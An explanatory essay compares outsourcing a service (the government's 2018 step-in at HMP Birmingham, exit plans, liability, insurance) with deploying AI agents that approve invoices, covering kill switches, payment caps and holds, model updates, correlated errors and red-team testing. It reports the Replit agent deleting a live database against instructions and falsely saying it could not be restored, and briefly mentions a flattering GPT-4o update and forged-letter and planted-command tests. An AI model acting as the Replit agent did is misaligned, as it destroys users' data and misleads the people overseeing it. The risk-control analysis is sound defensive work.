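The security company G4S began running Birmingham prison in 2011 under a 15-year contract, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Birmingham prison taken over from G4S by govt* (2018). Inspectors arrived on July 30, 2018 and found squalor, violence and barely concealed drug use. Some staff were asleep or had locked themselves in offices.

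The chief inspector of prisons, Peter Clarke, had no confidence that HMP Birmingham could improve without help. On August 16 he sent the government an "urgent notification", a rarely used public demand for action (HM Inspectorate of Prisons, *HMP Birmingham Urgent Notification*, 2018). The government stepped in four days later.

The government's own prison service took over for an initial six months. The Ministry of Justice announced three immediate measures: a new governor and senior team, 30 additional experienced officers, and 300 fewer places for prisoners while the work was under way. The cut in places resembles a partial demotion, since the prison kept operating but with fewer prisoners.

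G4S accepted that it couldn't make enough progress alone, so there was no fight over access like the one over the video game. In February 2019 the ministry extended the step-in, and on April 1 it announced that the two sides had agreed to end the contract about seven years early. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Birmingham prison contract ended*, G4S paid £9.9 million to cover the extra cost of the step-in and some essential maintenance, and its staff at the prison were to move to the public service on July 1.

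The ministry had expected conditions to improve quickly, but inspectors who returned in May 2019 found mixed results, according to Doing Time's *IRP Birmingham*. The prison had made too little progress on antisocial behavior and on work and education, and no meaningful progress in getting its many sex offenders to address their offending.

Inspectors saw remarkable improvements at HMP Birmingham by 2023 and judged it still stable at their next visit, according to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Report on an unannounced inspection of HMP Birmingham* (2026). In *Using failure to drive transformational change*, Clarke's successor, Taylor, gives much of the credit to an impressive governor.

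The takeover worked mainly because the client, the government, still runs most prisons in England and Wales itself, so it had an experienced governor and 30 officers to send. A company that has outsourced its only payroll team has no staff who could step in.

The takeover also came late, and even a good step-in clause is of limited use if nobody is willing to invoke it. In HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Birmingham*, Clarke dated the prison's collapse to the previous 18 months and called for an independent assessment of how it had happened. The prison service had been pressing G4S to improve for some time, but it took over only after outside inspectors had publicly raised the alarm.

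### Exit plans and why they fail

An exit plan sets out what the supplier must hand over, who will do the work next, and how long the supplier must keep helping. Under the British template, the supplier keeps a "virtual library" of the data needed to run the service and details of the commercial arrangements behind it. When the contract ends, the client can require help with the handover for a set period.

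Clients should agree to all this at the start. The Register's *About to outsource your IT?* (2013) points out that a planned exit near the end of a contract is much easier than an emergency one, especially if the supplier is insolvent. By the time it exits, the client will be in a poor position to negotiate for equipment or software it needs.

Even a detailed exit plan can fail if it assumes that the client can still run the service. Its former payroll staff may have retired or joined the supplier. The people who remain may not know why one group of employees gets a special allowance, because the supplier introduced the rule and never documented it. The client may receive all its data in a format that only the supplier's software can read. Any of these problems can force the client to keep a bad supplier or pay heavily to keep the service running, as Indiana did when it took over IBM's subcontracts.

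Geis notes that a third party can hold in escrow not only source code but also the names and contact details of the supplier's key employees, whom the client might want to hire in an emergency. But he also notes that a supplier has less reason to invest in a client's particular needs if the client can drop it at any time.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory requirements or harming service to its customers. It has to identify alternatives, plan the transfer of its data, and test and review the plan. The contract must also provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

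In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks and insurers to plan for both an orderly exit and a "stressed" one, such as after a supplier's collapse. A bank that rents an AI agent for a critical function would probably need an exit plan under either set of rules. The requirement to test the plan is the most useful part for any deployer, because a test can show that nobody still on staff understands the process.

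### Stopping an agent takes seconds, but noticing takes hours

The invoice company can stop its agent from approving payments by disabling the agent's account, without giving notice or negotiating access to a building. In practice this may not be immediate. If several copies of the agent use different credentials, the company has to disable all of those credentials, and if one remains valid for another hour, the agent can keep using it until then.

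The delay before anyone notices a problem is usually much longer. Suppose the purchasing system breaks down for six working days and 3,000 invoices pile up. The agent may approve payments of up to $5,000 by now, and a manager lifts the daily payment limit so that it can clear the backlog at its full speed of 360 invoices an hour. A fault starts with the first invoice, and nobody notices for eight hours:

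360 × 8 = 2,880 invoices

At an average of $400, the agent's 2,880 invoices are worth about $1.15 million. A team of clerks processing 60 an hour would have handled 480 in the same time, worth $192,000. If the fault affects 5% of invoices in both cases, the agent has made 144 wrong payments and the clerks would have made 24, so the agent does six times as much damage at the same error rate.

At this speed the agent handles one invoice every ten seconds. Disabling it in ten seconds instead of ten minutes would prevent 59 approvals, while noticing the fault after one hour instead of eight would prevent 2,520. To keep the total down to the clerks' 480, the company would have to notice the fault within 80 minutes. A deployer should therefore put most of its effort into finding faults sooner and limiting what an agent can do in the meantime.

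**An automatic trigger** can pause the agent without waiting for a person. Software outside the agent could flag invoices that look unusual, for example because they resemble one the company has already paid. Suppose 1% of invoices are normally flagged, and the software pauses the agent if it flags at least five in any batch of 90. At full speed, a batch takes 15 minutes. If a fault raises the share of unusual invoices to 10%, the software has about a 95% chance of pausing the agent after the first batch. Without a fault, there is still a roughly 7% chance that it pauses the agent at least once while the agent clears the backlog.

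This trigger can't detect a fault that leaves the amounts and suppliers on the invoices correct, such as the agent starting to code every repair as new equipment.

An **hourly cap** works even when nobody has thought of the fault in advance. With a cap of 100 invoices an hour, the agent would have handled 800 in eight hours. On an ordinary day it would still finish the usual 500 invoices in five hours. The backlog would take 30 hours instead of just over eight. A manager will want to lift the cap at that point, so someone else should have to agree to it.

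The company can also delay payments that it can't easily reverse. Most invoices aren't due for weeks, so holding each payment for 24 hours after approval does little harm. If the company finds the fault after eight hours, it can cancel all 2,880 payments before the bank receives any. Disabling the agent must also stop the payments already waiting, which was the point of Shajari's test with the trading agent. The hold should count only working days, or a fault on Friday evening could send money out on Saturday night, when nobody is checking.

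| Safeguard | Invoices approved before the agent stops | Payments already sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,880 | Up to 2,880 |
| Cap of 100 an hour | 800 | Up to 800 |
| Trigger on batches of 90, if it detects the fault in the first one | 90 | Up to 90 |
| 24-hour hold | 2,880 | 0 |

The safeguards work best together because they fail in different circumstances. A hold doesn't help with an error that takes six weeks to discover, but a cap still limits the number of such errors.

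### Replit's agent and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then said the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

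Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly and said that this should never have been possible. He said Replit was automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a new version of an application couldn't alter the data its users depended on. The company was also building a mode in which the agent could discuss and plan changes without making them.

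Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes, but no technical setting enforced this, and the agent still had the access it needed to make them. Replit responded by changing the agent's access for its customers generally, much as a supplier might change its procedures for every client after one serious failure.

Withdrawing the agent's access wouldn't have restored the records. Lemkin restored them from a working backup, which he might not have tried if he had believed the agent.

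### Who does the work afterward

Suppose the company once had six clerks, each processing ten invoices an hour, and has kept two. Once it disables the agent, the two can process 160 invoices in an eight-hour day while 500 arrive. They also have to check the 2,880 that the agent approved. If each can check 30 an hour, the two need six working days, during which another 3,000 invoices come in. The company then has a backlog as large as the one it used the agent to clear.

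Withdrawing only some of the agent's permissions could reduce the problem. If the fault affects payments but not account codes, the agent can keep suggesting codes and drafting approvals for the clerks. Claude Code's auto mode similarly goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks, but this helps only if the user has time to answer properly. With a backlog of 3,000, the clerks will be tempted to approve whatever the agent drafts.

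The company also needs a tested fallback. It could disable the agent for one day each quarter and have the clerks work from a list sorted by due date and amount. They would leave about 340 invoices unprocessed, which the agent could clear the next day in under four hours, even with the hourly cap. The clerks might discover that a password has expired or that nobody remembers how to handle a foreign credit note. One day can't show whether two people could cope for a week, so the company might also arrange for temporary staff who know its system. A second agent from another developer is a cheaper backup, but it won't help if the fault lies in the purchasing data that both agents use.

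If a developer supplies the agent, the contract can settle who pays for these measures. Checking the agent's 2,880 approvals at $2 an invoice costs $5,760, which the company could deduct from the developer's fee under terms like those of the British template. A company that runs its own agent pays the whole cost itself.

The step-out plan is also worth copying. Before the agent gets its permissions back, someone should find the cause, show that the correction works on old invoices, and decide at what volume to restart. Restoring an agent's access is as quick as removing it, and with 3,000 invoices waiting, many managers would restore it before anyone had found the cause.

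If the company leaves the developer, it needs the agent's instructions and decision logs, and every correction the clerks have made. Some of these may be stored in the developer's system with no way to export them. Losing the note about the haulage firm's tax would be like losing the one payroll clerk who understood the special allowance. The company can test its exit plan once a year by giving its saved instructions and last year's invoices to a competing agent and comparing the results.

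## Differences between a supplier and an AI agent that affect every stage

A developer might agree to pay for rechecking 2,880 invoices after a fault. The wrong payments are a bigger problem. If the recipients don't return the money, someone other than the agent has to bear the loss, because the agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it.

An agent's developer can also replace the model behind it overnight, and all the agent's copies tend to make the same mistakes. But a deployer can test, record and restrict an agent in ways that no supplier's staff would accept.

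### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

An outsourcing contract usually contains a warranty (a promise about the quality of the work), indemnities (promises to cover particular losses or claims) and a cap on the total the supplier can owe. If a payroll clerk at the supplier sends wages to the wrong account, the client can claim against the supplier without knowing which clerk did it.

Most off-the-shelf agents come with ordinary software terms, which Faegre Drinker considers much weaker:

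| | Typical outsourcing contract | Typical software terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | The supplier answers for what its staff do | The seller disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the output |
| Service levels | Speed, accuracy and volume | Availability of the platform |
| Indemnities | Certain claims that arise from the service | Mainly intellectual property and data breaches, often with tight limits |
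| Audit | The client may audit the supplier | The seller may audit the customer's use of its licenses |

Even a seller that accepts liability will usually cap it based on its fees. Mayer Brown points out that these fees may be small compared with the harm that a fast, autonomous agent can do. If the cap were one year's fees, the invoice company could recover at most $600,000 from its developer. If it had instead built the agent itself on a rented model that costs $3,000 a month, it could recover at most $36,000 from the model's provider, although the agent would be approving the same payments.

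The company would also have to show whose fault the loss was. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes the likely argument, in which the business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business set the agent up badly. Mayer Brown argues that responsibility should follow control, so whoever chose the model and wrote the instructions should bear more of the risk, but admits that this is often hard to apply. For example, a wrong payment might result from the company's untidy purchasing data, a change the developer made to the model, and a clerk who ignored a warning.

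Responsibility is easier to assign if the developer sells the result, such as correctly processed invoices, instead of the tool. The developer then cannot blame the agent for mistakes, just as a payroll supplier cannot blame its clerk. Faegre Drinker thinks such a supplier should still tell the client where it uses agents and get approval for each function.

Because the supplier pays for the agent's errors, it has good reason to decide carefully which invoices a person should check. The client can therefore leave most decisions about the agent's autonomy to the supplier, concentrate on results, and directly control only a few actions, such as changes to bank details.

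Two weaknesses remain. Mottau and McNamara warn in *AI agents*, their article for Allens, that suppliers often try to pass on the terms of the company whose AI they use, and that these terms can undercut the protection the client negotiated. The supplier may also be unable to pay what it has promised. If its agent makes the same mistake for 100 clients, it could owe each of them $600,000 in the same week, or $60 million in total. A supplier that relies on people rarely fails all its clients in the same way at once.

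### Insurance for agents

Insurance could fill part of the gap. From January 1, 2027, the American insurer Cowbell will offer a policy for businesses that deploy agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers an "AI Incident", which can mean that an agent exceeded its authorized scope, acted without a required approval, or changed its behavior over time. It may cover money lost through manipulation, so it might apply to a forged letter that diverts $60,000. It's less clear whether it would apply to an agent that misreads an invoice and overpays within its limits.

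To claim that an agent exceeded its scope, a company has to show what the scope was. A dated list of permissions and a log of approvals would be useful evidence.

Several insurers already cover narrower AI risks, but they have few past claims to base prices on, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Some in the industry are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organizations. Some insurers may also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event. A deployer would particularly want cover in both situations.

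The startup AIUC publishes a safety standard for AI agents, arranges audits in which testers try to make an agent fail, and offers insurance priced according to how safe the agent proves, as Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026, it announced a policy for the voice AI company ElevenLabs that covers data leaks and financial losses from false answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that depends on them. But it would also suffer if the agents it certified caused many claims.

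Another startup, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This is promising because the firm that pays for a failure would also be able to prevent it.

For now, an insurance premium is a poor guide to whether an agent is ready for more autonomy. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* explains that test scores depend on the model version, the test cases and the evaluator. Insurers that cover technology firms usually look at measures such as revenue and headcount instead, and the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover is "immaterial".

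The safest response to these differences is to limit the agent's permissions so that the deployer could bear the possible losses alone. Suppose the invoice company can afford to lose $100,000 and usually takes three working days to discover a fault. It should let the agent approve no more than about $33,000 a day, or a sixth of its usual daily payments. If it could discover faults within one day, it could allow $100,000 a day.

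### A new model under the same name

Outsourcing clients worry about losing particular people, so contracts often name key staff, such as the manager who runs the payroll, and require the supplier to give notice before replacing them and to arrange a handover. When one of them leaves, the rest of the team usually stays. Updating the model behind an AI agent is like replacing the whole team at once, but the agent keeps its name, account and permissions.

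Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley measured how much an update can change a model by giving the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The newer version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. The code itself wasn't necessarily worse, but the change would have broken any software that depended on the old format.

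In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company's tests before release had looked good, so a deployer can't rely on the developer to notice every change that matters.

Shajari argues that an agent shouldn't keep its authority after a relevant change merely because its identity is the same. This applies to changes in the model, instructions, tools or memory, including changes an agent makes to itself by learning as it works.

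Mayer Brown recommends that the client and the integrator jointly control significant changes to model versions, instructions and permissions. The logs should identify the model version behind each decision, and someone should have the right to restore the previous version. If the contract fixes the model version used in the pilot, it should also require notice before the developer retires that version.

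Staying on a fixed version only postpones the problem, because developers stop supporting old models and the new ones are often better. But resetting the agent's record with every new model isn't practical either. The Cloud Security Alliance's minimum periods add up to 14 weeks, so if the developer replaced the model every three months, the agent would never reach the highest level.

Fortunately, some of the evidence isn't about the model and is still useful after an update:

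| Evidence | After an update |
|---|---|
| Old invoices with known answers | Keep them and run them again |
| Proof that the payment system refuses payments above the limit | Keep, if nobody has changed that system |
| The cost of correcting each kind of error | Keep |
| The clerks' catch rate in seeded checks | Use for now, but measure again if the new version makes different errors |
| The agent's error rate on live invoices | Gather again |
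| Its resistance to forged letters | Gather again |

Retesting can be cheap. Suppose the company gives 3,000 recent invoices to both versions of the agent and they disagree on 60. A clerk can check those 60 for $120, whereas checking all 3,000 would cost $6,000. The company should also check a random sample of the invoices they agree on, since both versions may make the same mistake.

If the results are good, the new version can handle a random 5% of live invoices while the old one handles the rest. The new version should regain the riskiest permissions last. This might take a few weeks instead of 14, and the company could return to the old version at any time.

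### The same mistake in every department

Suppose a new tax rule affects 600 invoices a month, and anyone who reads it has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it. If six clerks read the rule separately and handle 100 of the invoices each, the company can expect 60 wrong invoices, and the chance that all 600 are wrong is one in a million. An agent with the same 10% chance also produces 60 wrong invoices on average, but it has a 10% chance of getting all 600 wrong. The company is also less likely to notice the agent's mistake, because identical copies of the agent will usually make the same one, whereas two clerks who treat the same supplier differently will eventually argue about it.

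*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often agents fail together. In the main experiment, two agents worked in turn on each of 18,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, rather than another model, scored the results. In a third of the tasks, both agents used the same model. In the rest, the second agent used a different model, from either the same company or another one.

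When two agents used the same model, they failed on 39% and 37% of the tasks. Both failed on 36.3% of the tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90%. With a model from another company, this overlap fell only to 79%.

Some of the overlap may come from the design, since a mistake by the first agent could mislead the second. But the effect also appeared in smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's work. Some tasks were probably harder than others, which would make any two agents fail together more often. The models were also small and failed far more often than a company would accept for payments.

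Better models make fewer errors, but their errors may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

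This limits what a company can gain by asking several models and taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but nobody could have known in advance which one.

Even in a very large panel, every model can get the same problem wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), about twice the share Chen had predicted from pairs of models. Seventeen problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

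Different models are still better than copies of one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how differently they structured their answers to open-ended questions. In separate tests, the most different pairs shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs, after allowing for chance. A model from a different provider may still make the same kinds of error, so the invoice company should test possible checkers on its agent's past mistakes and choose the one that catches the most.

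It also helps if the checker does a different task from the agent. A second model that reads the same blurred invoice may misread it in the same way, but a rule that compares the total with the purchase order can't make that mistake, and neither can a clerk who calls the supplier. Claude Code's classifier caught 89% of the planted commands even though the same developer built both it and the agent, perhaps because judging whether a command is dangerous is a different task from writing it.

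The same failure can also affect many companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents at different firms may behave alike if they use similar models, and that many critical services may depend on a few model and cloud providers.

### What 300 successes are worth

As with the pilot, a clean record on a few suppliers' invoices is worth less than its length suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for test cases that come in groups. If there are *n* cases in groups of *m*, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, the effective number of independent cases is roughly:

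*n*ₑ = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Suppose the agent handles 300 invoices without an error, but they come from only 12 suppliers, with 25 invoices each:

| ρ within each supplier's invoices | Effective number of cases | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Kaur notes that these are approximations. With 300 clerks, ρ would probably be low, because 25 different people would handle each supplier's invoices and wouldn't all misread the same layout. With copies of one model, ρ could be close to 1, because the company is testing the same model on 12 layouts whether it uses one copy or 300. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the same formula applies to repeated attempts by one model at a single problem, so if ρ is 1, 300 attempts provide no more information than one.

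The company also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no errors to compare. It can avoid much of the problem by choosing 300 invoices from 300 suppliers with different layouts, which would be close to 300 independent tests of the model. The fact that the copies are identical would then be an advantage, because the company would have tested the same model that every department will use.

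### Tests that no supplier would accept

Besides rerunning old invoices, a company can change only the bank account on 100,000 of them and see which of the agent's decisions change. The company can repeat the test the next day without the agent remembering the first one. A supplier's staff would get tired, learn the answers or refuse.

Kaur calculates that a targeted test can replace thousands of random ones. Suppose a team of testers would fool 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to fool the company's agent, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. Now suppose the company tests with random cases instead, and an unsafe agent fails one in 1,000 while a safe one fails one in 2,000. The agent would have to pass about 4,400 cases without a failure to lower the odds by the same amount.

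The calculation works only if the company knows how often the testers succeed against unsafe agents. To find out, it could copy its agent, remove the instruction to distrust requests for new bank details, and see how often the testers get through. No client could ask a supplier to set up a deliberately careless payroll team for comparison. The result is less reliable if the real agent recognizes the test.

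Records can be more complete too. The software that Khan and Kumar K S built to record coding agents' work needed a fifth of the space of the raw logs and could detect tampering. But a full log can still be inaccurate or unsafe. The agents requested 40 file changes that never took effect, about 1% of the total, so a list of requests would have been slightly wrong. The raw logs from 16 of the 45 sessions also contained what looked like passwords or keys.

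A company can also restrict an agent much more precisely than a person, for example by letting it read bank details but not change them. Shajari points out that such restrictions have to replace the restraint of an employee, who may refuse to do something even with permission because it looks wrong or could end their career. An agent may also stop when something looks wrong, but a company can't assume that it will.

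### Where to be stricter and where to go faster

A deployer can therefore expand some permissions faster than it would expand a supplier's scope, but should be slower with others:

| Decision about the agent | Pace compared with a supplier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more of the same reversible work | Faster | The company can test thousands of varied cases first |
| Moving to a higher payment limit | Slower | The contract and insurance may not cover the loss |
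| Keeping permissions after an update | Slower | The whole "team" has changed |
| Extending the agent to every department at once | Slower | One mistake can affect all of them |
| Replacing human checks with a second model | Slower | Both models may make the same mistake |

Assigning account codes is a good candidate for rapid expansion. The company could test the agent on a year of old invoices beforehand. If the agent then got every code wrong for a day, correcting 500 codes at $60 each would cost $30,000. The company might reasonably expand the agent's work from 5% of invoices to all of them in a few weeks, while a new outsourcing team would still be learning the exceptions.

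Raising the payment limit from $500 to $5,000 should take longer, however good the tests are. The company should first work out how much it could lose before anyone noticed a fault, and whether anyone else would cover the loss.
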